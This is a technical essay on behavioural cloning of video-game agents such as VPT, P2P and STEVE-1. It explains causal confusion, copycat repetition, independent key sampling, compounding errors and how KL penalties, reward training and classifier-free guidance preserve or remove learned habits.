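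One of the tests was Dark Room, a 9 by 9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent has 20 steps per attempt and gets a reward of 1 whenever it stands on the goal. It sees only its own coordinates, so it has to try squares and use the results. After training on 2,000 learning histories, the network found goals in new rooms and went back to them in later attempts. It also managed a 17 by 17 version that gives the reward only once per attempt. In another version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The training data included fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions, but the network did nearly as well as possible when tested on combinations it mostly hadn't seen.

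For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on expert play, and it failed to explore and learn in most settings. Memory length also mattered. The first signs of learning appeared when the memory covered about one attempt, and near-optimal learning required a memory of two to four attempts.

These results suggest that before a game agent could learn to search in this way, its training data would have to show people finding things out, and its memory would have to be long enough to include what they found. NitroGen takes in a single frame, so it lacks the memory, and any exploring it does must have another cause. Many of the people who filmed VPT's training videos presumably knew the game well already, so their play may be closer to the expert recordings that failed to teach exploration. But even an expert has to look for iron in a new world, so the videos probably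 contain some searching of the right kind. Laskin and colleagues also fed rewards directly into the network's memory, whereas an agent trained on human play would have to detect success from the screen, for example when an item appears in the inventory.

A longer memory can improve an agent without teaching it to search. Ehsani and colleagues found that training their household agent on stretches of 100 past frames instead of 10 raised the share of rooms it visited from 56.1% to 81.1% when it was told to visit them all. The agent may have kept better track of where it had been, but the longer memory seems to have made it better at almost everything. Its success at picking up an object that was in view from the start, which needs no search, also rose from 56.7% to 90.1%.

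In *Behavioral Exploration*, Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025) found a more direct way to teach exploration from demonstrations. They point out that a plain clone is slow to try unusual options. If experts take one route 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, a clone needs 20 attempts on average to take the rarer route. A policy that used the record of its earlier attempts could take it on the second attempt.

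Their method gives the policy two extra inputs during training, a history and a number for coverage. For each step in a recording, they pick other recordings at random to serve as the history. They then calculate how well that history and the rest of the current recording together cover the possible situations. When there is a fixed list of places, the measure is

coverage = 1 / Σ 1/(N(s) + λ), summed over the places s,

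where N(s) is the number of visits to a place and λ is a small positive constant. Take two places, A and B, with λ set to 1 to keep the sums simple. After one visit to A, coverage is 1/(1/2 + 1), or about 0.67. A second visit to A raises it to 0.75, but a first visit to B raises it to 1. The policy therefore learns which expert actions go with high coverage, given what is already in the history. When they run the policy, the researchers feed in its real past attempts and ask for high coverage.

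They tested this on a simulated robot arm with 90 household tasks and 50 human demonstrations of each. The policy was not told which task in a scene was the right one, so it had to try different tasks within 15 attempts. It needed a third to a half as many attempts as a plain clone. In a simulated maze, where the demonstrations came from a program, the policy visited more regions as they raised the coverage number.

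A clone that received its history without the coverage number could do considerably worse than a clone with no history, so memory and human demonstrations were not enough to produce useful searching in this setting. The policy searched because its designers used the coverage number to direct it towards doing something new. Its exploration was therefore a specified behaviour, but the result shows that supervised learning from demonstrations can produce a search that depends on what the agent has already done.

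### Changing what the agent has found

An experimenter can distinguish copied wandering from information-seeking by changing what the agent has already found and checking whether its search changes. What it found must no longer be on the screen. For example, a clone in the two-door game turns back from an empty room, but it may only be reacting to the sight of the empty room.

Suppose the doors close by themselves, and the clone has no memory. Each time it returns to the hall, it sees two closed doors and picks one at random, so it often goes back into the room it just left. It opens 2 doors per game on average, compared with 1.5 for a clone that remembers.

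In Minecraft, an experimenter could build two identical huts with a chest in each and steer the agent into the left one. In half of the runs that chest is empty, and in the other half it holds more useful items than the agent has time to take. The experimenter then leads the agent back outside, to exactly the same view in every run, and hands over control. There are three informative results:

- The agent chooses between the huts in the same proportions whatever was in the chest, and favours neither. This is what copied wandering predicts.
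- It tends to go back to the left hut even when the chest was empty. This fits the argument of Ortega and colleagues, since the agent's past frames show a player who went left. To rule out a simple preference for the left, the experimenter should steer it into the right hut in half of the runs.
- It goes back when there was something to collect and tries the other hut when there wasn't. Its search then depends on what it found.

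The test doesn't need many runs. Suppose the agent had 100 runs with each kind of chest, and tried the other hut in 50% of runs with one kind and 70% with the second. That difference would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

The third result would still leave open whether the agent had learned a general way of searching or only the habit, which players also have, of not going back to empty chests. To find out, the experimenter could put the agent in a world with a regularity that no recording contains, such as one where only huts with a blue door hold anything, and see whether it gets better at choosing huts. Laskin and colleagues ran a comparable test with a ten-armed slot machine. The good arms were nearly always odd-numbered in training and nearly always even-numbered in the test. The network trained on learning histories still found the good arms, but the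 network trained on expert play did not.

In Dark Room, they also filled each network's memory with play from different stages of another agent's training, from almost random to almost expert. The network trained on expert play mostly continued at the level of the play in its memory. The one trained on learning histories improved from that level until it was close to the best possible.

Dark Room is a very small game, and the recordings came from programs rather than people. Wagenmaker and colleagues used human demonstrations in some of their tests, but on robots. It is unclear whether anyone has run the test on an agent cloned from people playing a full-sized game. VPT's visits to villages can't replace that test, because an agent would find villages whether it wandered as its players did or kept track of where it had looked.

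## How can copying people produce behaviour that people do not show?

A clone that lacks information its demonstrators had may wander more than they did. Clones also do things that missing information doesn't explain, such as standing still for most of a run or walking into a block for minutes. This seems odd at first, because a policy with the lowest possible loss should stand still about as often as people do.

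That argument, however, covers only situations that occur in the recordings. It assumes that the network's output can express the players' choices and that each recorded action was a response to the image stored with it. A network can also predict the recordings well for the wrong reasons, which become apparent only when it plays.

### Repeating the last action

Causal confusion means predicting the demonstrator's action from something that accompanies the action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from a camera inside a car. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings the light and the brake nearly always go together, so the network can get a low loss by braking whenever the light is on. This fails on the road, because the light comes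 on only once the car is already braking. A network that can't see the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

In a game, the agent's own last action can mislead it in the same way. The Game-TARS team measured this habit, in which the agent predicts most steps correctly by repeating its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. An agent that receives only frames can have it too, since past frames reveal past actions.

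De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by printing the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen in three Atari games and adding it to the inputs in two simple control tasks. The clones learned from demonstrations produced by programs. Clones given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as clones without it, or never did. In Pong, the clone that saw the number predicted held-back demonstrations more accurately but played worse.

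They also cite an experiment by other researchers that compared driving agents in Grand Theft Auto V with and without access to the car's past path. The agent with the history predicted the demonstrators' actions better, but it drove just over half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied a lot. Pearce and Zhu saw a similar problem in Counter-Strike, where their agent often got stuck in doors and corners when given several past frames stacked together. Using a different kind of memory, updated one frame at a time, largely fixed this. Pearce and Zhu don't explain why, so copying is only one possible explanation.

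In VPT, null actions, in which the player does nothing, made up 35% of what human players did, because people wait for things to finish, pause between actions or go to get a glass of water. Early in the project, Baker and colleagues found that the share was far higher for their clone, often above 95%.

A simple model shows how a clone could be idle far more often than the players it copies. Suppose the game runs at 20 steps per second and players' pauses last one second on average, so a paused player has a 5% chance of resuming at each step. For pauses to fill 35% of the time, an active player must have about a 2.7% chance of pausing at each step. A clone with the same chance of pausing but only a 0.14% chance of resuming would pause for 35 seconds on average and be idle 95% of the time. In the middle of a recorded pause, "nothing" would be the most likely next action for both this clone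 and a perfect copy of the players, and that prediction would be right 95% of the time.

In this model, repetition alone doesn't explain the excess. A clone that repeated null actions with exactly the right probability would be idle 35% of the time, like the players. To be idle more often, it must also underestimate the chance of resuming. That chance is easy to misjudge, because nothing on the screen signals that a player is about to return to the keyboard. The error may also compound, because an idle agent's recent frames look like those of someone who has left the keyboard. Baker and colleagues don't say what caused the excess, and the way their early agents chose keys probably contributed to it too.

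The team deleted null actions from the training data because of this excess. They compared deleting no null actions, all of them, only those in runs of 3 or more, and only those in runs of 21 or more. Deletion generally helped and raised all the crafting rates. Deleting runs of 3 or more worked slightly better than the other versions, but the team learned this only after training its largest models with every null action removed. Keeping the shorter runs may have helped because short pauses can be part of a skill. In Minecraft's crafting screen, for example, a double click gathers all items of one kind. It consists of a click, a step without a click, and another click, and the middle step is a null action if the mouse is still.

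De Haan and colleagues tried to find the causes of the expert's actions rather than delete data, which treats only the symptom. They trained one policy while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so that it could act on any subset. Then they searched for the best subset, either by asking an expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions, or by letting the policy play and comparing rewards. They report that this resolved the confusion with far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger, a standard method of correcting cloned policies, needed.

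Other methods don't require asking the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents* describes one that works from the recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose how a run starts to identify misleading inputs, which they then hide from the clone. They applied this method to two simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Both their method and that of de Haan and colleagues work on separate input variables, such as the angle of the pole. A game agent receives pixels, so someone first has to turn those into such variables.

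### Do larger clones copy themselves less?

The problem might also shrink simply as clones grow. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* with P2P, the recent clone with a memory of 200 frames. They trained it on more than 8,300 hours of play from over 40 games, including Minecraft and Doom. Unlike VPT, P2P receives its own past key presses and mouse movements along with the images. The team kept this input despite the risk because it led the agent to hold keys down for several frames at a time, as people do. When trained on only a little data, the agent showed pronounced causal confusion.

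The first experiment used a toy version of the brake-light problem. A small network took as input whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake had been on a moment earlier, and three random numbers. All the training examples showed ideal braking. A single-layer network can express the correct rule, but training one made no progress towards it. Networks with more layers learned to brake for the obstacle, and deeper ones learned faster.

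For the full agent, they measured how much its choices depended on the images. They took recorded play, replaced some frames at random with frames from other scenes in the same game, and left the recorded actions alone. Their score is the sum, over many stretches of play, of

KL(π(images, actions), π(altered images, actions)),

where π is the policy's set of probabilities for the next action, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the agent only repeats its past actions, changing the images makes no difference and the score is zero.

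The score rose with model size, from 150 million to 1.2 billion weights, and with the amount of data, up to about 7,000 hours. This pattern did not hold for the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. So a large clone trained on plenty of data probably relies less on its own past actions than a small one does.

But a higher score doesn't always mean better play. It kept rising during training even after a model had begun to overfit, memorising its training data at the expense of new situations. It also doesn't show which part of the image the agent uses. A driver that brakes for the dashboard light would get a high score, because it also relies on the image. Yue and colleagues computed the score on recordings and don't report how often the agents stood idle or got stuck in live play. When they compared the models' gameplay videos, they chose the best of three runs from each starting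 point, which would tend to leave out runs where the agent idled or got stuck.

### Choosing each key separately

Baker and colleagues give an example of a clone that couldn't match the players even with unlimited data. Imagine a moment at which half the players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. Each of the four keys is down half the time. If the policy decides about each key separately, the best it can do is to press each one with a probability of 50%. Each of the 16 possible combinations then has a probability of

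(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 6.25%.

The policy's key presses therefore match one of the two combinations that players used only 12.5% of the time. It presses no keys 6.25% of the time, which no player did. In the remaining 81.25% it presses some other combination, such as all four keys at once. It presses each key as often as players did, so checking one key at a time would find no fault.

The same arithmetic can make an agent idle often. Suppose players always press exactly one of four keys, each a quarter of the time. A policy that decides whether to press each key independently will press none of them with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, even though players always press one.

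VPT's team began with this design. Listing every combination instead would have meant about 120 million options, from 20 keys and buttons and 11 sizes of mouse movement along each axis. The team left out combinations that make no sense in Minecraft, such as walking forward and backward at once. The shorter list also included whether the mouse moved, while a separate output with 121 options set the direction and size of the movement. Their formula gives 3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 2 + 1 = 8,641 combinations (the paper prints 8,461, apparently a slip).

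The two designs gathered and crafted at fairly similar rates, but the agent that chose each key separately took far more null actions. The team had deleted every null action from the agent's training data, so it can't have learned to do nothing from human examples. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the team has for the original 95%, and it suggests that part of that excess also came from the output design.

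Pearce and Zhu's agent also chose each key separately. They found this worked well enough, but could imagine situations where it wouldn't, such as a choice between stepping behind cover to reload and standing still to fire. A policy that mixes the two might step behind cover and fire at the wall.

At first, their agent produced one number for horizontal mouse movement and one for vertical, and training penalised the squared error. Given a choice of two paths, it steered between them. If half the players turn 30 degrees left and half turn 30 degrees right, the average squared error is lowest at zero degrees, which is straight at whatever separates the paths. They replaced each number with a list of possible movements, 19 horizontal and 13 vertical, so that the network could give a high probability to left and to right and a low one to the middle.

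Even a policy with the right probabilities can behave strangely if the program that runs it always picks the most probable option. Under that rule, Pearce and Zhu's agent would hardly ever have fired, jumped or reloaded, because these actions seldom had a probability above 50%. But sampling movements according to their probabilities made the agent jerky, so Pearce and Zhu used the most probable option for movement and sampled the other actions. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, tested clones on twelve games and found that sampling worked better overall than always picking the most probable action.

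P2P avoids the long list of combinations by choosing the parts of an action in sequence. A small extra network chooses up to four keys, then the mouse movement and mouse buttons, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. In the example from Baker and colleagues, once the network has chosen "forward", it can give "attack" a probability near 100% and "left" a probability near zero. Yue and colleagues report that the network also reduced causal confusion, but they don't separate its effect from the effect of more data.

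### Errors that accumulate

A clone's small errors can add up because its actions determine what it sees next. Once a mistake has taken it somewhere the recordings don't cover, it is more likely to make another.

A short calculation shows how expensive this can become. Suppose that at each step in familiar situations, the agent has a probability ε of making a mistake. Assume the worst, namely that after its first mistake it is lost and wastes every remaining step. A first mistake at step t of a run of T steps then wastes T − t + 1 steps. The expected number of wasted steps is therefore at most

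ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the length of the run.

If an agent acts 20 times a second and makes one such mistake in 100,000 steps, it wastes at most about 7 steps on average in a one-minute run of 1,200 steps. In a ten-minute run, the limit is a hundred times as high, about 720 steps. If the agent always recovered within a second, it would waste at most εT × 20 steps, or about 2.4 in ten minutes. So the speed of recovery matters most. But skilled players seldom get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of it.

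*Improving Behavioural Cloning with Human-Driven Dynamic Dataset Augmentation* (Malato, Jehkonen and Hautamäki, 2022) describes a behavioural clone that played Minecraft and had this problem with steps. It had to find a cave and mark it by throwing a snowball. A human player who walks into a block one step high jumps onto it and carries on, but the clone struggled to jump and could keep walking into the block indefinitely. It got stuck for very long periods in 14 of 20 games, which lasted up to three minutes each. Sometimes it also kept tilting the camera in one direction until it saw only sky or only grass, and so lost sight of anything that might have guided its actions.

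The usual remedy is to collect demonstrations in the situations that the agent gets itself into. The best-known method is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which works as follows:

1. Clone a policy from the recordings.
2. Let the policy play, and store the situations it reaches.
3. Ask an expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again, and repeat.

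After enough rounds, the agent has training examples for the situations it actually meets, so a mistake no longer leads to situations missing from its training data. If its error rate in those situations is ε, it makes an average of εT mistakes in a run of T steps, so the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square. It is hard to get ε low enough and to find an expert who will answer so many questions.

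Malato and colleagues compared three ways of adding corrections. In the version they call DAgger, the original clone serves as the expert, so their result for it is weak evidence about the method above. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the agent play, takes over when it gets into trouble, and adds a recording of the rescue to the training data. Their own method trains the agent on each rescue straight away and then discards the recording.

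All three corrected agents handled the camera much better. The two DAgger variants still bumped into things often but were seldom stuck for long. The agent trained by the new method had few collisions of any length, and it was the only one that got through some games without getting stuck. When it met a wall, it turned almost right round and walked on, as the expert had done. The comparison is limited, since all the games began at the same spot in the same world. But the corrections added only about 10% more data for the two DAgger variants, so a modest number of well-chosen examples seems to help a lot.

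Yue and colleagues used the same kind of rescue for P2P. When the agent got stuck or behaved oddly, annotators took control, steered it back on course and then handed control back. The team trained only on the human part of these recordings, so that the agent didn't learn to imitate its own mistakes. The corrections made up less than 1% of the data, and the team doesn't say how much these corrections helped.

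P2P also shows that some mistakes matter much more than others. In a maze in the shooting game Quake, the player must press three red buttons to open a door. Without instructions, P2P never pressed all three. Yue and colleagues explain that skipping a button changes the demonstrated behaviour only slightly. Each press is a brief moment in a long walk, so it contributes very little to the loss, but the agent can't leave the maze without it. The instruction "press the red button" raised the success rate considerably.

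### Actions paired with the wrong image

People take a fraction of a second to react. If a player fires a quarter of a second after an enemy appears, a recording at 20 frames per second pairs the shot with an image five frames later than the one that prompted it. It pairs the earlier image with another action, perhaps "keep walking". Kanervisto and colleagues point out that players can also plan an action and carry it out before the event they expect, which creates the opposite mismatch.

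This often does little harm. If the enemy is still on the screen five frames later, the clone can learn to fire at enemies, only a little late, as people do. The harm should be greater when the cause has disappeared by then. Suppose an enemy runs past a doorway and the player fires just after it has gone. To a clone without memory, the recording shows the player firing at an empty doorway, so the clone may fire at other doorways that nobody has passed. Nobody seems to have documented this behaviour, but it follows from the way the recordings pair images with actions.

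Kanervisto and colleagues measured the effect of reaction delay by shifting the actions in recordings from Atari games and Doom by d frames, so that the image from frame i was paired with the action from frame i + d. A positive d undoes a reaction delay, and a negative d makes it worse. They trained clones on the shifted data and compared their scores. No single d can be right for every action, because a shift that corrects a reaction to a surprise misaligns an action that the player timed in advance.

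Software can cause a similar mismatch. Pearce and Zhu had to infer their players' actions from data about position, speed and ammunition, and found that the lag between an action, its trace in those data and its appearance on the screen varied. A delay can also arise after training, if the agent takes too long to compute its next move. When Yue and colleagues gave P2P written instructions, the extra computation slowed it down and the camera sometimes shook. They attribute the shaking mainly to the delay, because the view has already changed by the time a correction takes effect.

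### Irrelevant details in the picture

A network may also predict actions from visual details that have little to do with the player's reasons. Kanervisto and colleagues give an example from Doom, where the plasma gun produces a long blue flash when it fires. Many images recorded while players hold down the fire button therefore contain the flash, and a clone can learn to fire when it sees blue. As with the brake light, the misleading detail here results from the action, but it doesn't have to. If players mostly hit upright brown things below green leaves, a network can predict those hits without learning what a tree is. In one staged scene, VPT seems to have mistaken a villager for a tree.

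Details that no person would notice can also affect an agent's behaviour. P2P learned from compressed video but received uncompressed images when it played. Yue and colleagues found that its output differed considerably between the two, so the agent looked good on recordings but played badly. Part of the difference came from two programs that shrank the images slightly differently, although the results looked identical to the eye. The team made the two programs match exactly and randomly varied the colours, sharpness and position of the training images. The random changes greatly reduced the difference and improved live play.

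VPT may have had a related problem. Baker and colleagues trained policies of three sizes on the web videos, and the smallest was the worst at predicting those videos but played best in the team's own copy of the game. They suggest that the larger policies focused too much on the look of web videos. After further training on recordings from the team's own copy, the largest policy was the best. This evidence is indirect, since the largest policy also trained for twice as many passes through the data as the others. But it is a reason to doubt that P2P's image scores are entirely good news, because an agent that relies more on the image may also rely more on its irrelevant details.

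### Telling the mechanisms apart

A single recording of an agent stuck against a block fits several of these explanations. The agent may be repeating "walk forward" because it was already walking forward, or it may have seen too few examples of a player standing right up against a block. Pfrommer and colleagues note that causally confused agents predict recorded actions well and perform badly when they act, but accumulating errors produce the same pattern.

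An experimenter can separate these two explanations by changing the past frames in the agent's memory. If the agent then jumps when it sees the same block, the original frames were stopping it from jumping. If it walks into the block whatever frames came before, it probably lacks training examples. Each mechanism in the table has a similar test, in which the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

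| Mechanism | Visible sign | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion with the last action | Long idle spells; the agent goes on with an action after the reason for it has gone | Keep the current image and change the past frames or actions. The next action changes with the history. |
| Separate choice of each key | Combinations no player uses; null actions when players are always active | Draw many actions at one moment. Each key has the human frequency, but the combinations don't. |
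| Accumulating errors | Normal play until something goes wrong, then no recovery | Place the agent in situations it got itself into, with varied histories. It fails in all of them, and a few human corrections help. |
| Reaction delay | Late responses; actions aimed at something that has gone | Shift the recorded actions by a few frames and train again. The timing changes. |
| Irrelevant visual details | The right action towards the wrong object; worse play after a harmless change in graphics | Change only the suspected detail, such as the colour of a flash. The action changes with it. |

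## What does fine-tuning keep, remove and add?

Developers rarely use a clone straight from pre-training. They train it further on narrower recordings, a reward, instructions or preferences, and then measure how well it does the new job. Side-behaviours lie outside that job, so these measurements mostly miss them. We have to infer what fine-tuning did to them from remarks in the developers' papers and the mathematics of the training methods.

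### Narrower demonstrations

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned VPT's foundation model on two sets of recordings. One, the early-game set, was the first five minutes of web videos whose accompanying text suggested a new world. These videos were already in the pre-training data, so fine-tuning only gave them more weight. After fine-tuning, the agent made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and collected 4.3 times as many logs, but the team saw no new behaviours.

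For the house-building set, contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house from dirt, wood and sand. Many of them spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and mining stone for better tools. After training on these recordings, the agent collected seven times as many logs as the foundation model and made 213 times as many crafting tables. It also made wooden and stone tools, which the foundation model had not made. The team noticed that the agent raided villages more often and hunted animals for food, but they give no counts for either.

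The rise in crafting tables may itself include a side-behaviour. The foundation model made 0.19 tables an hour, so a 213-fold increase comes to about 40, compared with the contractors' 5.44 in ordinary play. A player can keep using one table while they stay near it, and even someone who started a new house every ten minutes, with a new table each time, would make only six an hour. The house-building recordings all began in a new world and lasted at most 20 minutes, whereas the agent played for an hour, so it may have kept repeating the opening. Baker and colleagues present the increase as an improvement, and it was one for an agent that had hardly crafted at all.

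### Where did the extra raids come from?

The contractors may have raided villages while building houses. A village is a convenient source of wood, and the contractors could look for materials anywhere. But the team's description of the recordings doesn't mention villages, and looting chests would have used up time the contractors needed for building. Hunting is also an odd thing to learn from this task, since a Minecraft player hardly needs to eat in ten minutes.

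The raids may instead have come from the foundation model, which already raided villages. Fine-tuning could have increased them without teaching the agent anything about villages, simply by making it more competent. The number of raids per hour is

villages reached per hour × share of those villages raided.

Suppose the foundation model reaches 0.2 villages an hour and raids half of them, for 0.1 raids an hour. If the fine-tuned agent navigates better and reaches 0.4 villages an hour, it will raid twice as often while still raiding half the villages it reaches.

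This explanation is more plausible because, after only a few steps of fine-tuning on the house recordings, the agent became better at predicting a separate set of contractor recordings that contained no house-building task. The contractors made the house recordings in the team's own copy of the game, so training on them seems to have helped the agent imitate human play in general in that copy, including looting. The early-game videos came from the web and could not have helped in this way.

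Anyone can search the released house-building recordings for villages and opened chests. If there are almost none, the contractors can't have taught the agent to raid. If there are some, a researcher could remove those stretches, fine-tune again and see whether raids still increase. The researcher could also fine-tune another copy on the same amount of contractor play from a different task, such as collecting wood. An equal increase in raids would suggest that the cause is the agent's greater familiarity with the game. In both experiments, the researcher should record how many villages the agent reached as well as how many it raided.

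### Reward, and the pull of old habits

Reward training can erase a skill before the agent has found a use for it. VPT's training videos showed players smelting iron, but an agent that is still learning to collect logs gets no reward for knowing how to smelt. Training it to collect more logs may destroy that knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

To prevent it, Baker and colleagues added a KL penalty, a training term that penalizes the agent when its action probabilities differ from those of a frozen earlier copy of itself. The penalty also preserves unwanted habits, and a short derivation shows why.

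Consider a single decision. Let π₀(a) be the old probability of action a, π(a) its new probability, and Q(a) the reward the agent can expect after taking it. The standard form of the penalty leads to the policy that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − ρ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the old policy, and ρ sets its price. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a constant λ that enforces this and set the derivative for each action to zero:

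Q(a) − ρ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ρ − λ = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/ρ),

and for any two actions a and b,

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/ρ).

If both actions have the same value, the exponential is 1 and their proportions stay as they were.

Suppose the old policy, in a field, would dig for stone 50% of the time, chase a sheep 30% of the time and pick a flower 20% of the time. If all three choices lead to the same expected reward, the new policy makes them exactly as often as before. If digging is worth 0.1 points more than the other two and ρ is 0.2, digging rises to 62%, and the sheep and the flower fall to 23% and 15%. If digging is worth a full point more, which is the reward VPT gave for a crafting table, the sheep falls to 0.4% and the flower to 0.3%. The agent still chases the sheep one and a half times as often as it picks the flower, because those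 two choices have the same expected reward.

### How VPT's penalty differed

In Baker and colleagues' formula, the old policy comes first: ρ · KL(π₀, π). Read in the usual way, this is ρ Σ π₀(a) log(π₀(a)/π(a)), which weights each action by how often the old policy took it. The same method then gives a different solution,

π(a) = ρπ₀(a)/(λ − Q(a)),

with λ larger than every Q(a) and chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Actions of equal value still keep their proportions.

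Habits that reduce the agent's reward, however, survive better under this version of the penalty, because it grows without limit as the agent stops doing something it sometimes did before fine-tuning. When digging is worth a full point more, the agent digs 91% of the time, picks the flower 3.6% of the time and chases the sheep 5.4% of the time, about 13 times as often as under the standard penalty.

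The team also lowered ρ during training. They found that a high value kept the agent from learning to earn the reward and a low one failed to protect its skills, so they started at 0.2 and multiplied ρ by 0.9995 after each round. Over the roughly 4,000 rounds they ran, this brings ρ down to about 0.027. In the example, that cuts sheep-chasing from 5.4% to 0.8%. In theory, a habit that doesn't reduce the reward is unaffected, because its proportions are the same for any ρ above zero. In a real network, the weaker pull may fail to preserve the habit, because updates made for other reasons also change how the agent behaves in the field.

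Once the agent knows where its next reward is, most habits lower its expected return by delaying that reward. VPT's training multiplied a reward's value by 0.999 for each step of delay, so chasing a sheep for ten seconds (200 steps) reduces the value of all later rewards by about 18%, while a half-second hop reduces it by only about 1%. Before the agent has learned about the next reward, it values all its options about equally and keeps following its old habits. Baker and colleagues wanted this, because they expected humanlike behaviour to lead to new situations more often than random key presses would.

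Reward training may even reinforce some habits. The team rewarded the agent for obtaining iron ingots, so if a village chest contained one and taking it counted as obtaining it, training would encourage looting. Whether a habit lowers the reward is also a narrow test, because the reward doesn't account for effects on villagers or other players.

### The diamond-pickaxe runs

The team tested all this on the difficult task of obtaining a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes in a new world. The agent generally earned more reward for items that came later on the way to the pickaxe. The table shows the four main runs.

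| Starting point | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Foundation model | Yes | Reward of about 13; mined iron ore and made furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | Reward of about 25; diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of runs |
| Early-game model | No | Stalled after 100,000 runs at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of its runs, compared with 57% for people with the same goal, and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 15% for people. People made the diamond pickaxe more often than the agent did, in 12% of their attempts. The agent also learned to mine in efficient patterns, return to crafting tables it had placed earlier, and burn its wooden pickaxes as fuel once it had moved on to iron tools.

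Without the penalty, the agent ended up obtaining only the four items that the early-game model could already obtain. Baker and colleagues think it forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it was improving at the earlier ones. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the run without the penalty used a lower learning rate, so each update changed the network less. The lower rate probably doesn't explain the failure, because it was the best of the five the team tried, and at the standard rate the agent didn't even learn to collect logs.

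These results show that the penalty preserved skills the agent wasn't yet using. By the derivation above, it should also have preserved unused or unrewarded habits. But the team assessed these runs by the items the agent obtained, so we don't know whether the agent that made diamond pickaxes still picked flowers.

Reward training without a KL penalty doesn't always leave an agent with so few skills. *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) first trained a vision-language model on 3 million pairs of game situations and actions, then rewarded it for success on eight Minecraft tasks. The objective has no KL term, but it limits how much the policy gains from changing a lot in a single update. In tests on more than 800 tasks, the agent succeeded in 59.6% of mining and chopping tasks (compared with 6.0% for VPT), 68.4% of crafting and smelting tasks (0.8% for VPT) and 49.0% of combat tasks (3.6% for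 VPT).

Wu and colleagues' method gives every action in a successful run some credit, including the actions in a detour. The last action gets a credit of 1, which is multiplied by 0.995 for each step before it. The method then compares this credit with the average across attempts at the same task. If the agent kills a sheep on the way, success comes later, so the decision to chase the sheep and everything before it get less credit. Over many attempts, this should favour direct routes. Habits that take no extra time, such as hopping while walking, don't reduce the credit. Wu and colleagues measured success and the number of steps, which don't show what habits the agent still had.

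### Instructions

Unrequested behaviour is easier to identify when an agent has been given instructions, because we know what it was told to do. Baker and colleagues' early attempt with video captions shows that old habits can persist despite instructions. The agent travelled farther when told that it was going to explore, and collected more seeds when told to collect them. But the team could not get it to gather flowers or hunt on request, although the foundation model did both unprompted. When told to make a wooden pickaxe, the agent often made a stone one if it had the materials, as most players would.

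*STEVE-1* describes a more successful attempt. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, fine-tuned VPT using MineCLIP, a separate network that converts short Minecraft clips and pieces of text into lists of numbers. A clip and a description that match get similar lists. The training worked as follows:

1. Take a recording of play and pick a random moment up to 200 steps, or ten seconds, ahead.
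2. Convert the 16 frames that end at that moment into a list of numbers and treat it as the goal.
3. Train the policy to predict the actions that led there, with the goal as an extra input. Then pick the next moment and repeat.
4. Train a second, small network to turn a written instruction into the kind of list that a matching clip would produce.

This is called hindsight relabelling because the goal is taken from what happened, without asking the player what they intended. As with the SIMA team's hindsight labels, the agent also learns the player's detours, but the ten-second limit keeps them short. A long sheep hunt will often contain one of the randomly chosen moments, and it then becomes an example of hunting.

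The recordings also included VPT's own behaviour. About 39 million frames came from contractors who were building houses or trying to obtain a diamond pickaxe, and another 15 million came from several versions of VPT playing by themselves. The team switched between versions at random to get more variety, but avoided using two reward-trained versions in the same run because those versions all behaved much alike. One had started from the foundation model and another from the house-building model. The team noted the similarity only informally, but it suggests that reward training had removed much of the difference between them.

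Even after this training, the agent often ignored its instruction and followed its old habits. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this with a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. The network computes its action probabilities twice, once with the goal and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

π(a) ∝ π(a | goal) × (π(a | goal)/π(a | no goal))^λ.

Here λ is a strength that the user sets, unrelated to the constant in the KL derivation. Suppose that without a goal the agent would chop a tree 10% of the time, walk on 60% of the time and hit a sheep 30% of the time. The goal "chop wood" doubles the chance of chopping to 20% and proportionally reduces walking on to 53% and hitting the sheep to 27%. With λ at 5, chopping rises to about 94% and hitting the sheep falls to about 2%. As with the KL penalty, two habits that the goal affects equally stay in the same proportion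 to each other. But guidance would strengthen a habit that often accompanies the goal, so if players who chop wood also tend to hit sheep, a higher λ could produce more sheep-hitting.

At its best setting, guidance multiplied the wood collected by 15 and the dirt by 7.5. When told to collect each item, STEVE-1 gathered 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as an early-game version of VPT that had no instructions. When told to travel, it went 4.3 times as far.

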